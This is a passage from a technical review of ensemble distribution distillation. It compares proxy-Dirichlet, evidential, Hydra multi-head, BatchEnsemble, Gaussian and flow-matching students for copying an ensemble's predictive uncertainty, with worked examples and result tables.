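With 1,000 classes, over 99.9% of the likelihood gradient concerns classes that are almost certainly wrong. The student has to model their tiny probabilities nearly perfectly before it learns much about the correct class. The problem gets worse if the student makes a confident mistake partway through training. In Ryabinin and colleagues' example, with 1,000 classes and a student precision of 90,000, the gradient is about 1.5 on the correct class and over 1.4 million on the wrongly favoured one. Under mean distillation, both would be about 1.

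### Proxy targets

Of the three losses in the table that train a Dirichlet, only reverse KL keeps its focus on the correct class as the number of classes grows. But it needs a target Dirichlet, and the ensemble supplies only a handful of probability vectors. Ryabinin and colleagues therefore build a stand-in, the proxy Dirichlet, for each input:

1. Average the members' outputs to get p̄.
2. Estimate a precision from the members' spread, using an approximation by Thomas Minka: β₀ = (K − 1) / [2 Σₖ p̄ₖ (ln p̄ₖ − ℓₖ)].
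3. Set the target concentrations to βₖ = p̄ₖβ₀ + 1, and likewise add 1 to the student's, so that αₖ = exp(zₖ) + 1.
4. Train the student to minimise KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β)), divided by β₀.

The sum in step 2 equals (1/M) Σₘ KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ), which is mutual information with the two arguments of the KL divergence swapped. The two are nearly equal when the ensemble members disagree only slightly, so the formula amounts to solving I ≈ (K − 1)/(2α₀) for α₀.

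If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), their average prediction is (0.8, 0.2). The logarithms of their predictions average −0.231 and −1.753, while the logarithms of the average prediction are −0.223 and −1.609. Weighting the differences by the average prediction gives a sum of 0.8 × 0.0079 + 0.2 × 0.1438 = 0.0351, so the precision is 1/(2 × 0.0351), or about 14.3. Multiplying the average prediction by this precision gives (11.4, 2.9), and adding 1 to each value gives proxy concentrations of about (12.4, 3.9).

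The added 1 keeps every concentration above 1 for numerical stability. The reverse-KL gradient contains the derivative of ψ, which is 1.6 at x = 1 but grows to about 10,000 at x = 0.01.

Up to constants, the loss in step 4 has two parts:

Σₖ p̄ₖ [ψ(α₀) − ψ(αₖ)] + (1/β₀) KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The first part of the loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy used in mean distillation, and on its own it would keep increasing the precision. The second part pulls the student towards a flat Dirichlet. Its weight is 1/β₀, so the pull is stronger where the members disagree more. Dividing by β₀ also puts the loss on the same scale as ordinary distillation, so Ryabinin and colleagues could reuse ordinary distillation's training settings. With these changes, students converged on ImageNet, translation and speech recognition with 5,000 output tokens, although the speech student still appeared undertrained.

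Adding 1 keeps every concentration at or above 1, so the student's mutual information can't exceed that of the flat Dirichlet, which is 0.193 nats for two classes, 0.265 for three and 0.42 for a thousand. An ensemble's mutual information can easily be higher. The cap does no harm if the user only needs to rank inputs, which was Ryabinin and colleagues' aim, but it would mislead anyone who compares the student's scores with the ensemble's or uses the same alarm threshold for both. The added 1 need not distort the average prediction, because a student that matches the proxy exactly has exp(zₖ) = p̄ₖβ₀, and a softmax over its logits recovers p̄. Computing mutual information from exp(zₖ) alone would remove the cap, but the loss only weakly constrains values of exp(zₖ) close to zero.

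### What one Dirichlet cannot represent

A Dirichlet over K classes has K parameters. Specifying the mean uses K − 1 of them, which leaves one to describe everything else about the members' outputs. If those outputs form two clusters or lie along a curve, a single Dirichlet can't represent that shape.

A Dirichlet is also limited by its single precision, which governs the spread of every class. Suppose there are three classes, half the members output (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and the other half output (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). All the members give the third class a probability of 5%, but they disagree about which of the other two is likely. No Dirichlet can represent certainty about one class's probability together with uncertainty about the rest. With 1,000 classes this situation must be common, for example when every member is sure that a picture shows a dog but they differ on the breed.

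The table gives the best fit under each of the training methods above, in nats.

| | Average prediction | Total uncertainty | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) | 0.857 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Likelihood fit, α = (0.65, 0.65, 0.37) | (0.39, 0.39, 0.22) | 1.068 | 0.673 | 0.395 |
| Proxy before adding 1, (0.62, 0.62, 0.07) | (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) | 0.857 | 0.491 | 0.366 |
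| Proxy after adding 1, (1.62, 1.62, 1.07) | (0.38, 0.38, 0.25) | 1.081 | 0.884 | 0.197 |

The likelihood fit gives the third class 22%, although no member gave it more than 5%. This happens because maximising likelihood amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence from the members' outputs to the student's distribution. That divergence is very large if the student puts almost no density where the members' outputs lie, but putting density where there are none increases it comparatively little. The fit therefore covers both clusters and much of the empty space around them. In this example, total uncertainty is too high and the student attributes too much of it to noise in the data.

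Malinin and colleagues found signs of such widening. On CIFAR-10 test images, their student's uncertainty scores were distributed much like the ensemble's, apart from a longer tail of high values. On unfamiliar images, the student's scores were consistently higher than the ensemble's. They attribute this to the members' outputs forming several clusters or a crescent on unfamiliar images. They inferred these shapes from the scores and did not examine them directly, but the explanation is plausible because members that nearly agree form a tight cluster, which a Dirichlet can fit well. The inflated scores did not harm the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images, though Malinin and colleagues think they made the student less well calibrated than the ensemble.

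When the target is itself a Dirichlet, forward and reverse KL have the same minimum, so using reverse KL changes how training gets there but does not fix the misfit. The proxy method loses information earlier, when it reduces the ensemble to a mean and a precision. Ryabinin and colleagues write that they have no interest in modelling several modes or skew. Their method does preserve the average prediction, which the likelihood loss fails to do in the example. To represent the shape as well, a student needs a different output, such as the mixture of Dirichlets that Malinin and colleagues suggest.

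### Fitting a Dirichlet from labels alone

Evidential deep learning also trains one network to output a Dirichlet, but it uses only labelled examples and no ensemble, so it takes much less compute. Since 2022 it has drawn a series of theoretical objections, some of which may also apply to distillation because both methods output a Dirichlet.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, observe that estimating a distribution over probability vectors would require a sample of probability vectors. A labelled dataset contains only labels, and each input has just one true probability vector, so more labelling cannot produce such a sample. The paper also shows that the usual losses, which average an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution, are lowest when all the probability is on a single vector. A network that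 minimises such a loss reports complete certainty about that vector, however little data it has seen.

Evidential methods avoid this collapse by adding a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a flat Dirichlet. The uncertainty estimate then depends largely on λ. In a simulation by Bengs and colleagues with ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the fitted distribution was 0 at λ = 0.00001 and 9.2 at λ = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is certainty and 9.97 is complete ignorance. Their follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), generalises the result, suggesting that no loss on labels rewards faithful reporting of epistemic uncertainty in the way proper scoring rules reward faithful reporting of probabilities.

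Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, point out an error in the 2022 proofs but reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. For a wide class of evidential losses, they derive the exact target Dirichlet, whose concentrations are 1 + ηₖ/λ, where ηₖ is the true probability of class k. For an input with two equally likely classes, the target is (51, 51) at λ = 0.01, with a mutual information of 0.005 nats, and (6, 6) at λ = 0.1, with 0.040 nats. Neither target depends on the number of training examples, and in their experiments the measured mutual information stayed almost constant as the training set grew.

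In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared evidential networks with a reference, the distribution of predictions from networks trained on 100 freshly drawn datasets. The evidential spread differed substantially from the reference at every training set size and every λ they tried. They also showed that some losses do not determine the precision. If a loss depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, parameters of (9, 1) and (90, 10) fit equally well, and repeated training runs gave very different precisions. They think the scores are meaningful only relative to one another, which would explain why evidential methods can still do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) acknowledges the criticism but still uses evidential learning as a heuristic, with entropy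 regularisation and early stopping to prevent collapse.

Most of these objections weaken when an ensemble supplies the targets, because the members' outputs are the sample of probability vectors that labels can't provide. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) argued against forward KL for training on labels but noted that it is a sensible criterion when such samples exist. A Dirichlet student collapses to certainty only when the members agree, since a distribution narrower than their spread makes their outputs improbable. Its precision is also well determined, because Dirichlet parameters of (9, 1) and (90, 10) give the same mean but different average log-probabilities.

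A common evidential loss has the same two parts as the proxy loss, with the label in place of p̄ and the constant λ in place of 1/β₀. Distillation thus replaces a constant that the developer picks once with a value that the ensemble provides for each input. Shen and colleagues likewise conclude that distilling a set of trained models is the best use of a Dirichlet output, and they propose a teacher trained on random subsets of the data. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) uses random dropout within one network to produce varied targets with less compute.

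Two objections still apply when the student learns from an ensemble. First, Bengs and colleagues stress that the data contain no ground truth for epistemic uncertainty, and an ensemble doesn't create one. Second, the student learns how predictions vary under one training procedure. If the ensemble members differ only in their random seeds, this excludes the variation between datasets that Jürgens and colleagues use as their reference. A student that matches its ensemble can therefore still give uncertainty scores that are too high or too low.

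The other objection, which Shen and colleagues repeat from earlier work, is that a network that outputs its concentrations directly can give them arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data. This applies to a Dirichlet student as much as to an evidential network, because the loss determines the precision only where the ensemble has supplied targets. On a toy problem, Malinin and colleagues' student had low mutual information far from its training data until they added targets there.

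## Training a student with one output head per ensemble member

A Dirichlet student summarises the ensemble's outputs with one concentration per class, so it loses any pattern that a single Dirichlet can't represent. Hydra, proposed by Tran and colleagues, gives the student a separate output for each ensemble member. A shared network, the body, turns the input into a feature vector. M smaller networks, the heads, each turn those features into class probabilities, and head m is trained to copy member m. As in an ensemble, the average of the heads' outputs is the prediction, and their mutual information measures how much they disagree.

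This design requires no assumptions about how the members' outputs are distributed. Two heads can exactly reproduce the three-class ensemble from the previous section, which no single Dirichlet could fit.

### Moving the average outside the divergence

Write sₘ for the output of head m. Hydra's loss on one input is

L = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ sₘ)

Mean distillation minimises KL(p̄ ‖ s), which averages the members' predictions before computing the divergence. The multi-head loss gives each member its own head sₘ and averages the divergences KL(pₘ ‖ sₘ). If every head gave the same output s, this loss would equal KL(p̄ ‖ s) + I by the identity from the first section, so it would differ from mean distillation only by a constant. With separate outputs, the loss reaches zero only when every head matches its member, and the heads' mutual information then equals the ensemble's. Training only the average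 of the heads to match p̄ would not achieve this, because M identical heads can also have the right average.

By the identity, identical heads can't get below a loss of I, the ensemble's mutual information on the input, so I is the amount training can gain by separating them. For two members that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), this is 0.032 nats. It falls to 0.0003 nats if the members give the correct class 99.9% and 99.7%, as they might on a training image.

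A trained student can be checked by comparing its average loss on held-out inputs, at a temperature of 1, with the ensemble's average mutual information on the same inputs. If the loss is no lower, a single head that perfectly copied the ensemble's average prediction would have done at least as well. The comparison requires a KL divergence loss, so for the many implementations that minimise cross-entropy instead, the average entropy of the members' outputs must first be subtracted from the loss.

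### Temperature and the two training phases

Tran and colleagues raise the softmax temperature T during training, for the same reason as Malinin and colleagues. They multiply the loss by T² because a higher temperature shrinks the gradients by about that factor.

A higher temperature also enlarges small differences between members. If two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.999 and 0.997, a head that outputs their average is off by 0.001. At T = 5, the two probabilities become about 0.80 and 0.76, a head that outputs their average is off by 0.019, and the scaled gradient on its logits is roughly 90 times as large.

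Tran and colleagues first train the student with a single head on the ensemble's average prediction until it converges. They then add M − 1 copies of this head, including its weights, and train each of the M heads to match its own ensemble member. They report that Hydra sometimes had trouble converging without this procedure, and that training usually took longer when another initialization did work.

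At the start of the second phase, every head outputs roughly p̄, so the gradient on head m's logits is proportional to p̄ − pₘ. These differences sum to zero over the members. Since the heads still have identical weights, the gradients they pass to the shared body also cancel. The body therefore receives almost no signal about disagreement until the heads begin to separate, which happens slowly if the members' outputs are close together.

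### Head depth and cost

The main design choice is the depth at which the student branches into heads. Tran and colleagues usually take the early layers of a member's architecture as the shared body and repeat the remaining layers in every head. Their CIFAR-10 members were residual networks, which consist of blocks that add their input to their output. Each head in the CIFAR-10 student was a copy of the last block. For MNIST, each head had two hidden layers of 100 units. The teacher ensembles for CIFAR-10 and MNIST each had 50 members.

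| Dataset | Parameters, share of ensemble | Computation, share of ensemble | Parameters, multiple of one network | Computation, multiple of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.7% | 13.3% | 14 | 7 |
| MNIST | 17.6% | 27.7% | 9 | 14 |

A Dirichlet or mean-distilled student is 2% of the ensemble's size in every column that reports Hydra's share. Tran and colleagues call Hydra's increase in parameters slight, but this understates it, since Hydra is 9 to 14 times the size of a mean-distilled student.

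Almost all of the parameters that the student adds to a single network are in its heads. The published parameter counts imply that the CIFAR-10 body has about 199,000 parameters (B) and each head about 75,000 (H). For M members, the student has B + MH parameters and the ensemble has M(B + H). The student therefore has 42% as many parameters as a five-member ensemble, and this percentage falls towards H/(B + H), or 27%, as M grows.

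Shallower heads lower that floor. If each head were only the final linear layer, it would have 650 parameters, and 50 heads would make the student 12% larger than a single network. But a linear head can only reweight features that the body already computes. Gillis and Trappenberg place these last-layer ensembles at one end of a range of branching depths, where branching earlier makes networks more diverse but less parameter-efficient. Deeper heads also helped in Tran and colleagues' own test, where the disagreement among Hydra's heads on shifted CIFAR-10 images came closer to the ensemble's with three residual blocks per head instead of one.

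Memory and computation also grow with the number of classes, because every head needs an output for each class. If a translation model chooses from 40,000 word fragments and its last layer takes 1,000 features as input, one head has 40 million weights in that layer and ten heads have 400 million. Ryabinin and colleagues preferred a Dirichlet student partly for this reason, since it needs the same memory and computation as one network whatever the size of the ensemble. They also argue that separate outputs model the ensemble in excessive detail, which takes a more powerful student. Good performance then requires branching early, which raises computation and memory further. Their argument is strong for large vocabularies but weak for five members and ten classes, where the CIFAR-10 design would need only about twice the parameters of one network.

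Each extra teacher member adds a head, so the deployed student grows with the ensemble, unlike a Dirichlet student. Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022), in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, tried assigning several members to each head. With 20 members on CIFAR-10, going from 20 heads to 5 shrank the student from 19.2 to 7.6 million parameters. Its error fell slightly, from 11.5% to 11.3%, but its ECE rose from 3.7% to 6.5% and its uncertainty matched the ensemble's less well.

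They attribute the loss to reduced capacity, but averaging probably contributes too. By the identity above, a head trained on four members learns their average, and the variance of these averages is about a quarter of the variance of individual members. Disagreement within each group disappears even if the student has unlimited capacity.

### BatchEnsemble students

Wen, Tran and Ba introduced a different way to share weights in *BatchEnsemble* (2020). Hydra's members share whole layers, while BatchEnsemble's members share most of the weights in every layer. Member m's version of a weight matrix W is

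Wₘ = W ∘ rₘsₘᵀ

Here ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and rₘ and sₘ are vectors that belong to member m. Their outer product is a rank-one matrix that rescales the rows and columns of W. For M members, a layer with a inputs and b outputs needs ab + M(a + b) weights instead of Mab. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and four members, the layer needs about 266,000 weights instead of 1.05 million. In 2020, Mariet and colleagues used this design as a distillation student, training each of its members to copy one member of the teacher, as Hydra does with its heads.

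BatchEnsemble saves much more memory than time. Its members differ from the first layer onwards, so they have no shared features to compute once and reuse. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that a four-member version took 0.288 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-100 with all members running in parallel, compared with 0.390 for the full ensemble and 0.107 for a single network.

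Their remedy, latent BatchEnsemble, keeps the members only during training. All the vectors start at one, and a penalty keeps them close to one while each member learns from its own teacher. After training, the method averages the matrices rₘsₘᵀ and multiplies W by the result, which leaves a single network. This student was slightly more accurate than a mean-distilled one (79.5% against 79.1%) and ran at the same speed. But it no longer has separate members, so a user can't compute mutual information, which measures the disagreement between them. It is better thought of as an improved form of mean distillation.

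### Why the student's members end up too alike

On CIFAR-10 test images, the mutual information across Hydra's heads was less than a tenth of the teacher ensemble's. Plausible explanations are that the heads start from identical weights, that the ensemble members give nearly identical outputs on the training data, and that the shared body maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features.

The best-tested of these is the lack of disagreement on training data. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) measured the average KL divergence between pairs of members in a four-network CIFAR-10 ensemble. It was much smaller on training images than on test images because each network had fitted the training set almost perfectly. BatchEnsemble students that learned from the training images had very low diversity on test images. Adding random noise to the training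 images didn't help, but altering them to make the teacher's members disagree raised the students' diversity.

These students differed only in their transfer inputs, so the comparison is good evidence that uninformative targets make a student's members alike. The students were BatchEnsembles, but the same reasoning should apply to Hydra, because separating its heads on inputs with such targets barely lowers its per-member loss. The students were trained at a temperature of 4, so a higher temperature was not enough on its own to keep the members different.

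The evidence on copied starting weights is less direct. Ferianc and Rodrigues trained their student in one phase with all its heads from the start, without copying a converged head, and the per-member loss alone still produced no diversity. The problem can therefore occur without copying. Copying may still make it worse, but neither they nor Tran and colleagues report how much the heads disagree with and without copying when everything else is the same.

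The explanation based on the shared body applies specifically to unfamiliar inputs. If the body gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, each head gives the same output for both images, so the heads disagree no more on the unfamiliar image than on the familiar one, however different their weights are. In their work on last-layer ensembles, Gillis and colleagues call this feature collapse and distinguish it from heads that converge to the same function. The evidence for feature collapse comes from ensembles that learned from labels.

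### Evidence from shared-body ensembles trained on labels

Training on labels does even less than distillation to make heads differ. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that heads on a frozen body receive the same features, labels and loss, so training can lead them to similar functions even when their weights differ. In a distilled student, the targets differ at least a little from head to head. Results from label-trained ensembles therefore show that sharing a body can reduce disagreement, but they may overstate the problem for distillation.

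*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, measuring disagreement using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closely related to mutual information.

| Test images | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, heavily corrupted | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.277 | 0.010 |

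BatchEnsemble's accuracy, calibration and OOD detection were all close to those of one ordinary network. Zamyatin and colleagues also point out that rank-one rescaling can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings available to separate networks. This limit probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the students in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* used the same kind of rescaling and became more diverse when trained on better transfer inputs.

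*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports reliable uncertainty estimates on tabular and time-series data, and suggests that weight sharing restricts diversity mainly in convolutional networks. But Zamyatin and colleagues trained a BatchEnsemble without convolutional layers on MNIST, and its members still disagreed almost nowhere, which counts against that suggestion. They acknowledge that their networks were smaller than those in the original BatchEnsemble work and trained for less time.

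Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, give a formal account of what sharing a body costs. Their members share all the feature-extracting weights and differ in their output heads and in how strongly they scale each feature. With θ for the shared weights and φ for the rest, the mutual information of an ideal ensemble that varies both is

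I(y; θ, φ) = I(y; θ) + I(y; φ | θ)

An ensemble with one body has a single value of θ, so it can't represent the first term, disagreement about which features to extract. Suteu and Şerban expected this to matter little for corrupted images, which the body still represents reasonably well, but a great deal for images from other datasets.

Their results support this only in part. After fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the shared-body ensemble had an ECE of 1.5%, against 4.2% for a single network, but both had an AUROC of 80.3% for detecting images from very different datasets. However, all the methods started from the same pretrained network, including the deep ensemble, which reached only 81.6%. When Suteu and Şerban trained convolutional networks from scratch, the shared-body ensemble was worse than a deep ensemble at detection on CIFAR-10 (92.9% against 96.0%) and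 slightly better on CIFAR-100 (82.6% against 81.8%).

Gillis and colleagues found that more varied heads help detection only when the features are good, which also suggests that the body can limit detection. Their penalty on correlated activations lowered the AUROC for detecting held-out classes from 64.4% to 59.1% on a small network, but raised the AUROC for detecting similar datasets from 84.3% to 85.8% on a stronger one. None of these experiments distilled an ensemble. A Hydra body learns from the members' individual outputs, so it might preserve features that a body trained on labels discards. Feature collapse in distilled students therefore remains a conjecture.

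### Pushing the heads apart

Ferianc and Rodrigues responded to the lack of diversity with Hydra+, which trains all the heads in one phase with the loss

L = (1 − α)L₁ + α[(1 − β)L₂ + βL₃] + λL₄

- L₁ is the average cross-entropy between each head's output and the true label.
- L₂ trains the average of the heads to match the average of the ensemble.
- L₃ is Hydra's per-member loss.
- L₄ penalises similar weights. For each layer of each head, it adds (1 + cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between that head's weights and the average weights of all the heads.

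L₄ compares each head with the average instead of with every other head, so its computation grows with M rather than M². L₄ lengthened training by about 43% for a small network on SVHN and 6% for a larger one on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, Hydra+ matched the ensemble's histograms of uncertainty scores more closely than Hydra did. This is weak evidence that the student copies the ensemble's uncertainty, because the histograms can match even if the student and the ensemble are uncertain about different images.

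The more serious worry is that the heads' disagreement may not reflect the teacher's. In Ferianc and Rodrigues' experiments on toy data, most of the student's epistemic uncertainty came from L₄, which doesn't depend on the teacher. L₃ ties the heads to the members' outputs only on the transfer inputs. Far from those inputs, L₄ can make the heads disagree, but nothing ensures that they disagree where the members do. The method also needs a teacher with many members. When the teacher had only five, the students captured barely any of its uncertainty at any setting.

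Different weights do not guarantee different predictions. Gillis and colleagues penalised similar weights in a last-layer ensemble until the heads' weights were almost completely decorrelated, but the heads still gave nearly the same predictions on familiar images. When they applied the weight penalty to an intermediate layer of each head on MNIST, diversity between the heads' activations stayed at 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the layer above undid the change. Penalising similar activations raised it to 0.520. Hydra+ penalises similar weights in every layer of the heads, which may make the change harder to undo, but penalising similar activations or outputs is more direct.

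Weight-based control can work when the weights have a clear role. Suteu and Şerban adjust how many members rely on each feature. They found a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.85 between the similarity of the members' feature scalings and the benefit of averaging their predictions.

The heads can also be configured differently from one another. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), five heads with different dropout rates and adapter ranks gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen identically configured ones. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) found that ensemble diversity collapsed during training, so the heads' disagreement is worth tracking throughout training, not only at the end.

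Hydra fits a fixed set of head weights to each ensemble member, as if those members were the only ones of interest, although they are a sample of the networks that training could have produced. Park and Lee argue that this invites bias, so they treat the weights as random draws from a distribution. Their student can then generate new members as well as imitate the ones it was trained on.

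## Students with more flexible output distributions

A multi-head student can copy any pattern of disagreement, but it needs a head for every member. A Dirichlet student is small but describes the whole spread on an input with a single precision. Three designs from 2025 fall between these two. Gaussian distillation fits a distribution over functions to the ensemble, flow matching trains a small network to generate the members' logits, and credal distillation predicts a range for each class probability.

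### Gaussian distillation

For a regression task with one output, Park and Lee model an ensemble member as

f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x)ᵀz, with z ~ N(0, I)

Here μ(x) is the mean prediction, Φ(x) is a vector of q learned factors, and z is a vector of q independent standard normal numbers. A single network with q + 1 outputs computes μ and Φ. To sample a new member, the user draws z once and uses it for every input. This makes f a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal.

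The variance of the prediction at x is ‖Φ(x)‖², so a user can compute the disagreement without sampling. The covariance between two inputs x and x′ is Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′). Suppose there is one factor, equal to 0.5 at input a and −2 at input b. A draw of z = 1 then raises the prediction at a by 0.5 and lowers the one at b by 2. The student thus captures the fact that members with high predictions at a have low ones at b. A Dirichlet student can't represent this relationship because it describes each input separately.

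For classification with K classes, the same idea applies to the logits:

f(x) = μ(x) + L Z Φ(x)

Z is a K × q matrix of standard normal numbers, and L is a learned K × K matrix. The user samples Z several times, applies the softmax to each resulting logit vector and computes the mutual information across the samples. L is the same for every input, so the covariance of the logits at x is ‖Φ(x)‖² LLᵀ, and only its scale changes with the input. In this respect the student is about as restricted as a Dirichlet, though the restriction matters much less after the softmax, because variation in the logit of a very improbable class has almost no effect on the probabilities.

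### How the fit differs from Hydra's

With linear heads, a Hydra student has nearly the same form: shared features multiplied by weights that belong to one member. Where Hydra fits one fixed set of weights to each member, Park and Lee average over the weights' possible values, using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the network as it is, and work out which values of z probably produced each member's outputs on the transfer inputs.
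2. Keep those estimates as they are, and update the network by gradient descent so that it fits the members' outputs better.

With one factor, the first step estimates member i's weight as

ẑᵢ = Σⱼ Φ(xⱼ)[fᵢ(xⱼ) − μ(xⱼ)] / (σ² + Σⱼ Φ(xⱼ)²)

The sums run over the transfer inputs, and σ² is the variance of a noise term that keeps the fit stable. Without σ², this would be the ordinary least-squares estimate, which a linear head would learn under a squared-error loss. Including σ² shrinks the estimate towards zero, but less so as the sum in the denominator grows. Park and Lee's objection that fixed weights cause bias should therefore matter most when there are few transfer inputs.

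For classifiers, it may matter more that Gaussian distillation fits logits while Hydra fits probabilities. For the earlier pair of members, which give the correct class 99.9% and 99.7%, Hydra gains only 0.0003 nats by separating its heads, but their gaps between the two classes' logits are 6.9 and 5.8, a much clearer signal.

EM can get stuck in a poor solution. Park and Lee therefore begin by fitting the network and the members' weights together, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to a standard normal distribution. On a small housing dataset, this starting point gave better and steadier results than a random one, except when the number of factors was very small.

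The student's size depends on the number of factors, not the number of members. On the housing data, a student with 10 factors had about 1,900 parameters, against 6,650 for Hydra and 90,000 for the 50-member teacher. The student can generate more members, but they add no information about the teacher. With a four-member teacher, the variance estimated on one input still has a relative standard error of about 82%, though the student may reduce this by averaging across inputs. Park and Lee also prove an error bound, which loosens with distance from the nearest transfer input.

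### Flow matching

Park, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching*, assume no particular shape for the members' outputs. (This is a different group from Park and Lee.) Their student learns to turn random noise into logits that a member might have produced. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a transfer input x and the logits z₁ that one member gives for it.
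2. Draw a noise vector z₀ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.
3. Pick a time t between 0 and 1 and compute the point zₜ = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀, which lies on the straight line from the noise to the logits.
4. Train the network to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from t, zₜ and x, using squared error.

To generate a sample, the user draws new noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1 in a few steps.

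Many lines pass near any given point, and squared error is lowest when the network predicts their average direction. Suppose two members have logit gaps of 2 and −2 between two classes. At t = 0, the noise is independent of the member, so the average direction points at 0, midway between them. At t = 0.9, a point at 1 almost certainly belongs to the member at 2. The noise in the gap is the difference between the noise in two logits, so its standard deviation is 4√2, or about 5.7. Reaching this point requires noise of −8 for the member at 2, about 1.4 standard deviations from zero, but 28 for the member at −2, about 4.9 standard deviations from zero. The direction at this point is 10, which moves the point from 1 to 2 over the remaining 0.1 units of time. Samples therefore end up in two clusters, one at each member's value, which a single Gaussian over the logits could not represent.

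Sampling is fast because the large network runs only once per input, to extract features. A small network then runs three to seven times per sample and can process many samples in parallel. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-100 timings, the large network took 1.4 milliseconds for one image, and the small one took 0.10 milliseconds per evaluation for a batch of 256 samples. Seven evaluations add about 0.7 milliseconds, so predicting with 256 sampled members takes about 1.5 times as long as a single prediction.

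The method also worked on LLaMA-2-7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model, using a network with 1.6 million parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the flow student had an ECE of 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for a mean-distilled student and 9.1% for the teacher.

On CIFAR-10 test images, the flow student matched its teacher more closely than a proxy-Dirichlet student did on every measure Park and colleagues tried, including the Wasserstein-2 distance, which compares the whole set of predictions on an input and not only their average. This is good evidence that the student copies the teacher's spread, but only on images like those it was trained on. Even on those, the student's predictions were less diverse than the teacher's when the transfer inputs were unaltered training images. In detecting SVHN images, the student reached an AUROC of 93.4% and the teacher 93.5%.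 But Park and colleagues used the entropy of the average prediction as the score, so this result doesn't show whether the student preserved the disagreement among the teacher's predictions.

Reusing a noise vector in the flow student does not reproduce any one member's behaviour across inputs, a limitation the Gaussian student avoids. Training matches noise vectors to members separately for each input, so the same vector may produce one member's logits on one image and another member's on the next.

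### Park and Lee's comparison

Park and Lee compared their student with several others, all of which they trained themselves. One baseline distils each ensemble member into a separate small network, with no shared weights.

For regression, they trained 50 networks with two hidden layers on each of six small datasets and distilled them into students with one hidden layer. They measured how often the true value fell inside the 95% prediction interval, and a good student should match the teacher's rate.

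| Dataset | Teacher | Separate small networks | Hydra | BatchEnsemble | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 96.1% | 94.1% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Concrete | 95.2% | 94.3% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Energy | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Wine | 97.5% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 96.8% |
| Power plant | 97.0% | 96.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.1% |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 96.1% | 96.5% | 94.1% | 90.8% | 97.6% |

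The Gaussian student is closer to the teacher than Hydra or BatchEnsemble on every dataset, though only barely on Concrete. The separate small networks are even closer on three of the six datasets, but they have roughly 20 times as many parameters. Coverage tests disagreement only indirectly, because the width of the interval also depends on the estimated noise in the data. A student with too little disagreement can still have good coverage if the noise makes up most of the interval.

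For CIFAR-100, the teacher had four members with 23.5 million parameters in total. The students had about 0.4 million, except for the separate small networks, which had 1.5 million.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 81.4% | 0.72 | 1.41% |
| Separate small networks | 79.3% | 1.04 | 12.90% |
| Hydra | 77.4% | 1.29 | 12.70% |
| Latent BatchEnsemble | 79.6% | 1.01 | 13.42% |
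| Proxy-Dirichlet | 67.6% | 1.24 | 7.35% |
| Flow matching | 64.2% | 1.67 | 11.35% |
| Gaussian | 79.7% | 0.90 | 9.45% |

The Gaussian student has the best accuracy and NLL of the students, but its ECE is nearly seven times the teacher's. Park and Lee write that their method consistently outperforms the others, but the proxy-Dirichlet student has a lower ECE both here and on CIFAR-10 (2.1% against 2.8%), though its accuracy is lower.

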